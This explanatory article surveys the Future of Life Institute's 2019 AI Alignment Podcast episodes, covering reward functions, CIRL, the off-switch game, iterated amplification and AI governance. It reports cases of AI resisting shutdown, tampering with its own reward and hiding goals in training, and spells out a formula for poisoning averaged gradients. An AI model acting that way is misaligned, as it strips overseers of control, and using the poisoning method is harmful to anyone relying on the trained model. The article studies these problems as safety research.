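# The Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast in 2019

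## The podcast, its host and its 2019 guests

The AI Alignment Podcast was a series of long interviews about how to build artificial intelligence that does what people want. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, produced the series, and Lucas Perry hosted it. The first episode, dated 25 April 2018 in FLI's listing, was Perry's interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who studies how machines can infer people's preferences. Guests on the six other episodes that year included the philosophers William MacAskill, who discussed moral uncertainty, and Peter Singer, who discussed whether moral facts exist.

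The format hardly changed. Perry talked with one guest, occasionally two, for about an hour, and FLI published the recording with a full transcript and a list of topics. Perry often asked guests to "unpack" a technical term, then restated the answer to check his understanding. Guests still used a lot of unexplained jargon, so the conversations probably suited listeners who already followed the subject a little.

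FLI also ran a general podcast, which Ariel Conn had hosted for several years. The *FLI October 2019 Newsletter* announced that Conn was leaving the role and that Perry would take over. The general podcast covered a wider range of topics. In the last months of 2019, its guests included the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who discussed the nature of physical reality, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who discussed consciousness and myth.

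### Alignment and reward

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its users or designers intend. Perry sometimes used a broader definition, in which the system should match human values, desires and goals. A system could meet the first definition but not the second by doing what its owner intends while harming everyone else.

Many of the 2019 conversations assume some acquaintance with reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that scores the system's behavior during training. For example, software that chooses what each visitor to a video site sees next might earn one point for every minute the visitor keeps watching. At first the software chooses more or less at random. When a choice earns many points, training makes similar choices more likely. If a film of false claims about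 vaccines holds people for forty minutes and a doctor's talk holds them for four, the software learns to show the film. This can happen without any malfunction, because the engineers rewarded minutes watched even though they wanted satisfied or well-informed viewers.

### The 2019 episodes

The Future of Life Institute's *Our content*, an archive of Perry's work, lists thirteen episodes of the series for 2019.

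| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
| 30 January | El Mahdi El Mhamdi | Sabotage of distributed machine learning |
| 21 February | Joshua Greene | Human thought and moral judgment |
| 6 March | Geoffrey Irving | Alignment through debate |
| 11 April | Rohin Shah | Survey of technical alignment, part 1 |
| 25 April | Rohin Shah | Survey of technical alignment, part 2 |
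| 23 May | Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson | Consciousness and value |
| 22 July | Jade Leung | AI governance |
| 16 August | Jeffrey Ding | China's AI strategy |
| 17 September | Stuart Armstrong | Turning human preferences into a utility function |
| 8 October | Stuart Russell | The book *Human Compatible* |
| 15 November | Wendell Wallach | Machine ethics and governance |
| 16 December | Jan Leike | Recursive reward modeling |

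In February, Perry announced that episodes would come out every other Wednesday instead of monthly. The podcast did not keep up that pace, and June had no episode.

Seven of the thirteen episodes are about technical approaches to alignment. Perry divided the field into technical research, governance (with strategy and law) and ethics, and invited guests from all three.

### Sabotage, thought and consciousness

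El Mhamdi's work was also technical, but it concerned reliability more than intentions. In FLI's *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), he began with an old puzzle from computer science. Three generals besieging a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, and one of them may be a traitor. The traitor tells one general "attack" and the other "retreat". When the two honest generals compare messages, each sees a contradiction, but neither can tell which of the other two is lying. If messages carry no signature, no procedure can guarantee agreement once a third of the participants are corrupt.

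Machine learning has a related weakness when many computers or user accounts supply the corrections from which one model learns. Each correction is a gradient, a long list of numbers that gives a direction in which to adjust the model, and the usual method is to average them. A single saboteur who knows what the others have sent can make that average anything they choose. If *n* participants send gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, and the last wants to move the model in direction *u*, that participant sends *n·u* − (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ₋₁), and the average is exactly *u*.

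Outliers move a median less than an average. In El Mhamdi's example, a billionaire walks into a room of poorly paid academics, and the average income jumps while the median barely changes. But a gradient can have millions of coordinates. If honest gradients differ by about ε on each of *d* coordinates, the total distance between them is about ε√*d*. An attacker can put that whole distance into one coordinate and still be no farther from the honest gradients than they are from each other. With a million coordinates, that change is about a thousand times larger than the honest differences on the same coordinate. El Mhamdi's group responded by combining a median over whole gradients with medians taken coordinate by coordinate. The work is relevant to alignment because a system that learns from what people do online also learns from a few hyperactive accounts with an agenda. El Mhamdi's illustration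 assumed that most people online are honest, which El Mhamdi called "very optimistic".

Greene, a Harvard psychologist, studied how the human brain combines concepts. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same concepts, so the brain must also record who did what to whom. Greene's laboratory scanned people's brains while they read such sentences and trained a program to recognize the patterns of activity. Using activity from one small region of the temporal lobe, the program could identify which animal was doing the chasing better than chance, even when the sentence was passive and the word order was reversed. Greene told Perry, in FLI's *Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene* (2019), that such regions seem to work like variables in a computer program, slots that different concepts can fill. Greene thought the neural networks of the day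 captured this ability badly, and gave the example of a picture of a goat, a dog and Winston Churchill on roller skates in a rowboat, which a person can describe at once. Current models routinely describe such pictures, whether or not they use anything like these slots.

The other half of the conversation was about moral judgment. Greene and colleagues asked people about a self-driving car that will kill nine pedestrians unless it swerves and kills its one passenger. Some participants were first asked what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people. Nearly all chose swerving, which gives a nine-in-ten chance of survival. Participants who did this exercise were more likely than others to approve of a policy of swerving. The effect remained when the comparison group did a control exercise in which the odds did not match the number of people. It also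 appeared when participants divided real money between a more effective charity and a less effective one.

The result's value as moral guidance is less clear. When someone has equal odds of being anyone, the selfish choice is also the one that saves the most lives, so the exercise favors one moral theory from the start. Greene acknowledged this, saying that people with consequentialist leanings, including Greene, will welcome the shift, as will anyone who already trusts the procedure.

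Johnson and Gómez Emilsson, cofounders of the Qualia Research Institute, hold that consciousness is as real as electromagnetism and that mathematics can describe it exactly. They disagree with functionalists, who identify a mind with the algorithm it runs. In their podcast episode, FLI's *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019), Johnson asked whether the moving kernels in a shaken bag of popcorn simulate a mind in agony. He argued that no objective fact settles which algorithm a physical object is running, so functionalists cannot say which experiences exist.

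A functionalist can reply that a real computation must also respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Gómez Emilsson answered by imagining a machine in which, at this moment, the brain's algorithm amounts to a metal ball rolling down one track. If you remove all the unused tracks, the ball rolls exactly as before, yet the functionalist has to say that something about the experience has changed. That is a fair difficulty, but the physical alternative has one too. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson propose that an experience is pleasant to the degree that the brain's natural rhythms are in harmony, like notes in a chord, but it remains unclear why harmony in electrical activity should feel like anything.

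Johnson suggested that alignment may be much easier than many researchers think, because the things people value may share one ingredient, pleasant experience. Those researchers think human values are so intricate that a slight error in specifying them would lose nearly everything worth having. The evidence offered was that a chocolate bar and a religious experience activate the same brain regions, which is weak evidence that people value them for the same reason. Johnson also conceded that someone could accept the theory of pleasure without accepting any duty to maximize pleasure. Perry pressed the worry that such a view ends with the universe converted into matter arranged for pure pleasure. Johnson answered with a preference for continuity over "big unilateral moves", which reflected temperament more than it addressed the worry with an argument.

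### Governance and China

Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, was working on moral machines before most alignment researchers had heard of the idea. In FLI's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), Wallach described machine ethics as starting from simple devices. At first, designers can foresee every situation and program the right response. When they no longer can, the machine needs some ethical routines of its own, and full moral agency is far beyond that. Alignment research instead began by assuming a highly intelligent system and asking how to make its values match ours. At FLI's first conference in Puerto Rico, Wallach found that most people discussing value alignment did not know machine ethics existed. Wallach criticized both fields, saying they had put the cart before the horse and produced few working systems.

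Wallach had since moved toward governance. The standing problem there, which David Collingridge described, is that a technology is easiest to regulate early, when nobody knows what it will do, and too entrenched to change by the time its harms are plain. Wallach and a colleague proposed committees to monitor each emerging field and look for gaps in its oversight. Each committee would try technical fixes and company self-regulation first, then "soft law" such as standards and codes of conduct, and only then legislation. People kept telling Wallach that somebody should do this, but nobody had.

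In FLI's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), Leung, then head of research at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defined governance very broadly as everything that bears on a good transition to advanced AI apart from the technical work of building safe systems. This includes laboratories, journalists, reputations and flows of money and talent, as well as governments. Leung wanted researchers to stop sorting problems into short-term and long-term and instead ask how high the stakes could rise as AI improves. The erosion of privacy, for example, is a present-day complaint that could also be an early case of societies giving up basic values for efficiency or control.

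Leung also criticized researchers for paying most of their attention to a few private laboratories. One reason, which Leung considered good, was that those laboratories might build the technology. Another was that the people there were familiar and easier to deal with than governments. Leung admitted being unsure what to recommend instead. According to GovAI's profile, Leung later worked as governance lead at OpenAI, then in government as chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the British prime minister.

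Leung worried about competition because rivals take risks they would otherwise avoid. Ding, who led the same center's work on China, agreed that the rivalry was real but thought "arms race" was the wrong name for it. In FLI's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), he argued that AI has no equivalent of the ironclad warships that Britain and France could count in each other's fleets in the nineteenth century. He saw the contest as more about which country can absorb advances from abroad and spread them through its economy. Ding ranked China second to the United States, and Perry cited Ding's estimate that China had about half the American capability.

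Ding thought talk about China's AI capabilities mattered even if it was exaggerated, because others would use it to justify what they already wanted. For example, a leaked American memo cited Chinese AI in support of centralizing 5G networks, though the two had little connection. Ding also gave the hypothetical example of a joint cancer project that gains China ten points and the United States eight. An official who cared only about the American lead would reject it, and patients would die unnecessarily. Ding was also skeptical of the ethical principles that Chinese institutions had just issued, which resembled Western ones. He thought they would be ineffective without enforcement or research money, and said the same of principles from Google and Microsoft. Ding returned to the institute's podcast to discuss the race question again in *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025).

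### Absent guests and later years

Two researchers whose names often come up alongside these interviews were not among the 2019 guests. Paul Christiano, whose ideas several guests discussed, gave long interviews in October 2018 and August 2019 to a different podcast, that of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Andrew Critch did appear on FLI's podcast, but in September 2020. The subject, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020), was "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", a paper Critch had written with David Krueger. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.)

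The transcripts also reached readers outside FLI's site. Gómez Emilsson (2019) reposted the whole of *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* on a personal blog. A later episode, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment*, was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the discussion turned to whether anyone had yet observed a system that behaves well in training in order to hide other goals.

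The AI Alignment Podcast eventually merged into FLI's general podcast. By the episode *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Perry was welcoming listeners to the Future of Life Institute Podcast and introducing Shah as a guest for the fourth time. Gus Docker now hosts the show and was still interviewing researchers about AI risk in April 2026 (Future of Life Institute podcast feed, 2026).

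## Rohin Shah's survey of alignment research and Paul Christiano's ideas

In April 2019 Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at CHAI who read unusually widely about alignment. He had started in September 2017, reading about twenty hours a week on top of his own research, and by 2019 he was summarizing new work every week in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He guessed that between one and ten percent of people in the field, probably closer to one, were trying to follow all of it. Perry gave him two episodes to explain other researchers' work.

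### Theory first, or better tools now

*An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)* draws its biggest contrast between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the many researchers trying to make existing systems do what people want. MIRI expected future systems to be vastly more intelligent than people. The most intelligent beings tend to decide what happens, so people would stay in control only if they arranged it very precisely. MIRI therefore wanted guarantees close to mathematical proof. Experiments cannot provide those because a pattern that holds in weak systems may fail in much stronger ones, so MIRI looked for a theory of intelligence. Shah admitted that the plan sounded "kind of dumb" as he described it, and said this was because the theory did not exist yet.

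Much of MIRI's published work was about embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it acts on. Standard theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can in principle model all of it. A real machine cannot hold an exact model of the world, because the world includes the machine. It can also tamper with its own inputs. Shah imagined a trading system whose reward is the number in a bank account. A clever enough system might work out which memory cell holds that number and write a larger one there. After reading MIRI's essays, Shah was convinced that nobody understands how intelligence works, though he warned that he found MIRI hard to follow and might have missed progress.

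Researchers at CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind mostly worked in smaller steps. CHAI tried out ideas in toy environments, while the safety teams at the two companies tried to make similar methods work in harder settings such as Atari games and simulated robots. Shah thought of the reward function as a bad user interface, because anyone who writes one implicitly claims to know the best behavior in every situation the machine could meet. It is easier to pick the better of two clips of behavior, or to demonstrate the task. Nobody claimed that these methods would work unchanged on a superintelligent system, but researchers hoped that enough small advances would add up.

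The incremental work was put to use fairly soon. When Shah returned to the podcast in November 2021, he described how OpenAI had used human feedback to teach its language model GPT-3 to summarize news articles. He said such models already had much of the knowledge a task required but did not use it the way people wanted. Methods for learning from comparisons and demonstrations were well suited to that problem.

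### Trying to help

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had a more ambitious goal. He wanted a training scheme that would produce aligned systems at any level of intelligence, using methods like those of the day but much improved. He hoped to preserve corrigibility, which Shah summarized as trying to help one's overseer. A corrigible system can still make mistakes. If it buys apples because it wrongly thinks its user likes them, when the user wanted oranges, it is still trying to help.

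Shah preferred this weaker target for two reasons. First, guaranteeing that a system will always succeed requires assumptions about the world, since even well-founded beliefs can turn out wrong. Second, he thought the worst outcomes would come from a superintelligent system that applied all its intelligence to some goal of its own, and a well-meaning mistake seemed less dangerous to him.

Mistakes can also be catastrophic. In 2021 Shah gave the example of a system that presses a big red button, mistakenly believing that it brings happiness, and launches nuclear missiles. He agreed that people ultimately care about what a system does, but he still thought it useful to ask separately what it is trying to do and whether it is competent enough to do it, because the two questions call for different research.

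Christiano also argued that a generally intelligent system that was even slightly corrigible would probably find it easy to infer that its user wants to keep control of their resources, understand what is going on and not be lied to. A system trying to help would act accordingly, which might leave the user able to notice and correct its other faults. Shah pointed out that the systems of 2019 could not make such inferences unless engineers built them in. Language models can now readily state these facts about users. This meets the intelligence half of Christiano's condition but doesn't show that the models are corrigible, because a system can know that people dislike being lied to and still lie.

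Some later researchers wanted to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Robert Wiblin describes a proposal by Max Harms to train an AI only to defer to human control, with no moral values of its own. Harms reasons that any additional goal, even "make the world good", gives the system a reason to resist being shut down.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's scheme for building corrigible systems is iterated amplification, which alternates between two steps. Amplification makes an overseer more capable by giving it AI helpers. Distillation trains a faster system to imitate the result. In Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah attached some made-up capability levels to the process:

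1. Start with a person, who is slow but assumed to be corrigible, at level 5.
2. Train a fast system to imitate the person. The copy is imperfect, so it comes out at level 4.
3. Give the person a hard question and many copies of the fast system. The person splits the question into smaller ones, hands those to the copies and combines the answers. Together they reach level 8, but slowly.
4. Train a new fast system to imitate the whole group. It reaches level 7.
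5. Give copies of the new system to the person and repeat.

The process works only if amplification gains more than distillation loses. In Shah's example, the fast system goes from level 4 to level 7 in one round. If the helpers had raised the group only to level 5, distillation would have returned the system to level 4.

The trained system approximates a tree of subquestions. A person receives a question and passes parts of it to other people, who know nothing about the original question and can pass on parts of their own, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Each round of amplification adds a layer to the tree. If everyone asks ten subquestions, there are a million questions six layers down, far more than any real team could handle. The hope is that a trained system could give roughly the answer the whole tree would have produced, without anyone having to run it. Debate,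 in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, relies on a similar tree, but the judge sees only one path through it.

One open problem is whether the fast systems stay corrigible through distillation. Christiano hoped the overseer would always be smarter than the system in training. A group at level 8 sets the rewards for a system that will end up at level 7, so it should be hard to fool. But even correct rewards may not be enough. In 2021 Shah described an experiment in which researchers trained a system to play a simple platform game. The coin it had to collect was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the system still jumped expertly over the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end and stayed there. Every reward in training had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards. An overseer in Christiano's scheme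 could have the same problem, since it can only grade behavior in situations that come up during training. Shah thought specialists could have predicted this particular result, so he did not count it as strong evidence that systems will learn truly bizarre goals.

Another open question is the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that such a tree can solve every problem people care about. As a hard test, Shah suggested asking people who know no differential geometry to solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject. Each person would get ten minutes, so nobody could read the whole book. If a very large number of such people could not solve it between them, a system that began by imitating them would have the same limitation. Ought, a research organization, was looking for the tasks that seemed hardest to break up and testing whether teams could do them anyway. Shah thought it might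 be trying something similar with literature, asking people about a book that none of them had read.

OpenAI provided some encouraging evidence in 2021, when it summarized entire books by breaking the job into parts. But a book is fairly easy to divide, because one person can summarize a chapter and another can combine the summaries. It is much less clear how to divide the last problem in a geometry textbook into ten-minute pieces, since solving it may depend on a concept that takes weeks to absorb.

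Shah had doubts about amplification and debate even if they worked in principle. Both assume generally intelligent systems, and he was not sure anyone would build those. They might also need so much computation that companies would choose something cheaper. Shah said neither worry troubled Christiano, who had listed computational efficiency as a requirement. The distillation step helps because users would run only the fast system. Since Christiano knew about the problems and was still optimistic, Shah did not put much weight on his own pessimism. His alternative was to keep improving the incremental methods until systems learned people's everyday wishes and became corrigible as a result, which he called a "very hand wavey speculative intuition".

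The worry about generality looks weak now, because by 2021 Shah was already saying that large models trained on huge collections of text offered a concrete path to general intelligence. The worry about cost has held up better, since an overseer with many helpers still costs more than one with none.

### One agent or many services

Shah's most detailed dispute was with Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler's 210-page report, published in January 2019, forecast Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which advanced AI would arrive as many bounded services instead of one unified agent. Each service, such as a translation program, does a particular task with limited resources and time. AI research also consists of such tasks, so services could gradually take it over and speed up progress without any system rewriting itself. Because creating a new service is also a task,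 the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

Drexler thought this would be safer as well as more likely. Long-term plans to gain power are of little use for a short, bounded task. People could also watch which services use which others, and could ask why if, for example, the head of a paperclip company started consulting a synthetic biology service.

Shah agreed that services would probably come first, but he expected integrated agents to overtake them, based on the recent history of AI. Engineers used to build speech recognition and image classification systems out of separate hand-designed modules. Once they had enough data and computing power, they trained a single network to do the whole job, and it did far better. Shah thought this was because separate modules pass each other only what their designers thought to include, so each one works from incomplete information.

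According to Shah, Drexler answered that this holds only for narrow tasks. Most parts of a large undertaking have little to do with each other, so sharing everything gains little, while splitting the work saves computation. Shah replied that people split up work because their brains are small. A company needs specialists because no employee can keep the entire business in mind, and a machine with far more computing power than a brain would not have that limitation.

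Shah and Drexler continued by email. Shah posted some of Drexler's replies in Shah (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of Drexler's report with a long discussion below it. Drexler thought general agents looked simpler and more efficient only because people imagined them as a closed box and forgot how much machinery would have to be inside. Shah came to think that the argument mixed up the question of whether AI will consist of transparent modules or opaque, integrated systems with the question of whether an integrated system will pursue long-term goals. He still disagreed with Drexler about modules, but he was less sure that they disagreed about goals, because he too could imagine an integrated system that stuck to bounded tasks.

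The researcher Wei Dai raised a different objection in the same discussion. Drexler hoped that people would have time to build strong defenses with superintelligent services before anyone built a dangerous agent. Wei Dai asked why somebody wouldn't make an agent right away by connecting a service that writes plans to one that carries them out. Shah answered that people could at least inspect the plans. That is an advantage, but Wei Dai had already pointed out that someone in a hurry could leave out the parts meant for human readers. The timing matters a great deal for Drexler's position because, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he assumed that someone would eventually build a self-improving agent and was counting on services to help contain it.

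Shah has turned out to be mostly right about integration. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on AI and specialization, observes that the leading companies' general models are the best at nearly every task AI can do well, and that few specialized models compete with them. Drexler later accepted that language models had weakened his argument that a general system would be too complex to build, but he noted that a general model can do a narrow job. A company can use the same model to translate contracts and to check code, with separate instructions and limits for each. Drexler's advice about how to use the technology still has supporters. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues now recommend building AI out of agents with deliberately limited abilities and budgets, alongside the effort to make individual models larger.

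### Limiting a system's impact

Another approach is to prevent a system from doing anything catastrophic, without trying to make it do exactly what people want. This could be easier, because far more kinds of behavior are harmless than ideal. One version reduces the system's reward whenever the system changes the world too much.

The difficulty is measuring change. A method called relative reachability penalizes a system for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if the system had done nothing. Without the comparison to doing nothing, a household robot might try to stop its owner from eating a sandwich, because eating it is irreversible.

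Alex Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, looks at goals instead of situations. It asks how well the system could pursue various other goals after an action, compared with doing nothing. A simplified version scores an action *a* as

*R*(*a*) − *λ* × average of |*V*ᵢ(*a*) − *V*ᵢ(nothing)|

Here *R*(*a*) is the reward for the task, *V*ᵢ measures how well the system could then achieve goal *i*, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Gains count because Turner most wanted to discourage actions like acquiring resources or disabling an off switch, which help with almost any goal.

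Shah doubted that a system under such a penalty would be much use. Many things people want from AI would have a large impact, and a cure for malaria would have one by almost any measure. If the limits got in the way of valuable work, he expected economic pressure to remove them. Turner disagreed and was working on the problem. The design suggests a reply to Shah, that useful work need not give the machine much more power. A system could help design a drug without gaining the means to do many other things. Whether that holds for the most valuable tasks is an empirical question. Shah complained that researchers kept asking whether penalties prevented disasters without asking what a penalized system could still do.

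### Faults that remain hidden

Shah was keener on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained system, because it could help with almost every other approach. He recalled researchers using an image classifier to generate pictures of barbells. The pictures always included a muscular arm. Somebody was always lifting the barbell in the training photographs, so the classifier had not learned quite the concept its makers intended.

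But Shah warned against using interpretability to find and fix faults one at a time. Suppose a system has thirty serious faults and the available tools can detect twenty of them. If engineers retrain the system each time they find a fault, then after twenty repairs the tools will detect no more faults, but the other ten will remain. Shah said he would be pessimistic about any system in which interpretability had found ten or twenty different errors, even if engineers had fixed them all.

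### Why Shah was fairly optimistic

Shah told Perry he was optimistic compared with many others in the field, though probably pessimistic compared with the average person. His optimism came partly from promising research. He also expected that researchers could persuade more people to take the problem seriously, and that developers could coordinate well enough to invest in safety. And he put less weight than many colleagues on the idea that advanced AI would single-mindedly maximize some long-term goal.

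In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that August, Shah's very rough guess was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in disastrous ones, and researchers would then fix the underlying problem. He cited fairness as a precedent, since the discovery that AI systems treated groups of people unequally had led to a great deal of research.

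The interviewers asked about failures that nobody recognizes, such as a system that hides its intentions. Shah thought people would probably see attempts at deception in weaker systems first and investigate them. He conceded that he had no particular argument for why they couldn't miss the signs. That is a large gap, since he also believed that any extinction caused by misaligned AI would almost certainly involve deception.

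Perry invited Shah back in April 2020, together with the researcher Buck Shlegeris. The Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* lists topics including the probability of an AI catastrophe, impact penalties, and whether AI would advance gradually or in a sudden jump. In late 2021 Shah had a written discussion with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

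By his November 2021 appearance, Shah had moved to DeepMind. He put the chance of extinction from AI pursuing unintended goals at about 5%, or 10% if the people most concerned about the long-term future did nothing. These odds were much the same as in 2019, but he said he had not worked them out afresh, and he had become less sure of the arguments on both sides. He said people do not ruthlessly maximize anything, so perhaps neural networks won't either, but he also noted that evolution selected people for reproduction and they still invented condoms. Shah did not think the uncertainty was a reason to relax. He argued that someone who cannot prove a pan on a lit stove is hot should still not touch it, and that nobody yet had a positive argument that building general AI would be safe.

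Shah was later the lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety. One of its main defenses against misaligned systems is "amplified oversight", in which people use AI to help them judge what other AI systems produce. This resembles the amplification step in Christiano's scheme.

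## Stuart Russell on machines that are uncertain what people want

Christiano wanted to train systems that try to help. Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, thought the problem began earlier, with the field's definition of an intelligent machine. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, in 1994, included a section on what would happen if AI succeeded. But Russell told Perry that it struck him only around 2013 that the field had been thinking about AI the wrong way. His book on the subject came out on 8 October 2019, the same day as the podcast episode about it, the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019).

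### The standard model

Russell called the usual approach the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. Economics, statistics and control theory use a similar approach, and Russell thought they all had the same flaw. The approach works while machines are weak, because people can reset a machine and correct its objective. If a machine were more intelligent than its makers, a wrong objective would set up something like a chess match between the machine and humanity, which humanity would lose.

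When someone asks a friend to fetch coffee, the friend knows not to empty the person's bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. A standard-model machine lacks this background knowledge. A self-driving car whose objective is to reach the airport would keep going even if its passenger had just learned that their child was in the emergency room.

Russell thought social media already showed the damage. He argued that the companies' software, which chooses posts to maximize clicks, changes people instead of just showing them what they enjoy. It pushes them toward extremes, he said, because people with extreme views click more predictably. He offered no data for this in the interview, but the mechanism doesn't require software that understands politics or psychology. If small shifts in someone's tastes lead to more clicks, the software can learn by trial and error to cause them.

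### Learning what people want

Russell instead proposes a machine that serves human preferences but is uncertain what they are. It would treat a request for coffee as evidence of what someone wants, not as its whole purpose. If the only gas station for 250 miles has no coffee, the machine should ask whether tea would do.

Such a machine has to learn about preferences from what people do, including what they say and write. One technique for this, inverse reinforcement learning, works backward from behavior to a reward function that would explain it. Russell said his group had worked on the technique for a little over twenty years, originally for other purposes.

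In April, Shah had explained a drawback of the basic technique to the Future of Life Institute. The machine treats a person's behavior as data without accounting for where it came from, then adopts the inferred reward as its own. A robot that infers that someone wants to pick up a coffee cup will start picking up coffee cups itself.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models the problem as a two-player game, also called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*). The reward depends on the state of the world *s*, each player's action, and *θ*, which stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ* and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Because both players try to maximize the total reward, the human has reason to teach and the robot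 to watch and ask questions, without anyone having to program these behaviors separately.

Hadfield-Menell, who developed CIRL with Russell and others, discussed it in January in Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Beneficial AGI 2019)* (2019). He admitted to "incredible difficulty" in explaining what the idea was for. He had come to see it as a new definition of success, based on whether the person and the machine together act rationally. Engineers already work this way. Someone building a robot vacuum writes an objective, watches what the robot does, changes the objective and tries again. The usual theory leaves that person out. Hadfield-Menell thought that debate and Drexler's AI services could both be described as particular strategies within the CIRL game.

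He acknowledged that the game simplifies things. The human's preferences never change, and both players can see the whole state of the world. The human also knows *θ*, which fits poorly with Russell's view that people can be uncertain about their own preferences. Russell had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and said he was uncertain which group he belonged to. Hadfield-Menell told Perry he had been thinking about a harder version of the game, in which people discover their preferences as they go.

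### The off-switch argument

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective if someone turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about what people want would remove that reason. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide.

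As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Average value to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 |

Deferring wins because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If *U* is the action's value and E means "the average of", the general form is

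E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be less than 0 or the average of *U*. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Deferring to the human has no advantage when the robot is certain what the action is worth. If it is sure the value is +10, acting and deferring both yield 10 when the human makes no errors, and any chance of human error makes acting better. Acting can also be better when the robot is confident but not certain. Suppose it gives +10 a probability of 0.95 and −20 a probability of 0.05. Acting yields 8.5 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge yields 9.5. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so acting is better if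 the human is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this, and pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also worked out the benefit of deferring for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(correction)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and its slope *π*′ measures how strongly that decision depends on the action's real value. Pr(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore does better by deferring when it is unsure and the human is discerning. But designers can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be less useful.

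Even a little human error can be enough to make a robot stop deferring to people. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes a robot that thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading, the robot should book without asking. That seems acceptable for a hotel, and a machine that corrects for people's mistakes may serve them better than an obedient one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli, Russell and others to that effect. But the robot's confidence depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Neth argues that a correct prior is presumably as hard to write down as a correct objective, the difficulty Russell's approach was supposed to avoid.

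Perfect human judgment does not guarantee that a machine will defer to people, either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has checked which version of an operating system some code works on. Its user knows which version the computer has but can't see the result of the check. A sensible yes or no from the user can therefore be wrong for that code, and it can be best for both if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

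### Stop, watch and then act

Shah raised another difficulty in his April interview. A robot facing shutdown would do better to disable the switch, stop what it was doing, watch people until it was nearly sure what they wanted, and then pursue that. In the first example above, a robot that could find out *U* for itself would earn the same 6 as one that deferred, and it would still be running for the next task.

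Shah did not think this was so bad, as long as the true reward was among the possibilities the robot took seriously. The robot would then settle on the true reward or one practically indistinguishable from it. He thought engineers probably could not specify the possibilities well enough, though he wasn't sure.

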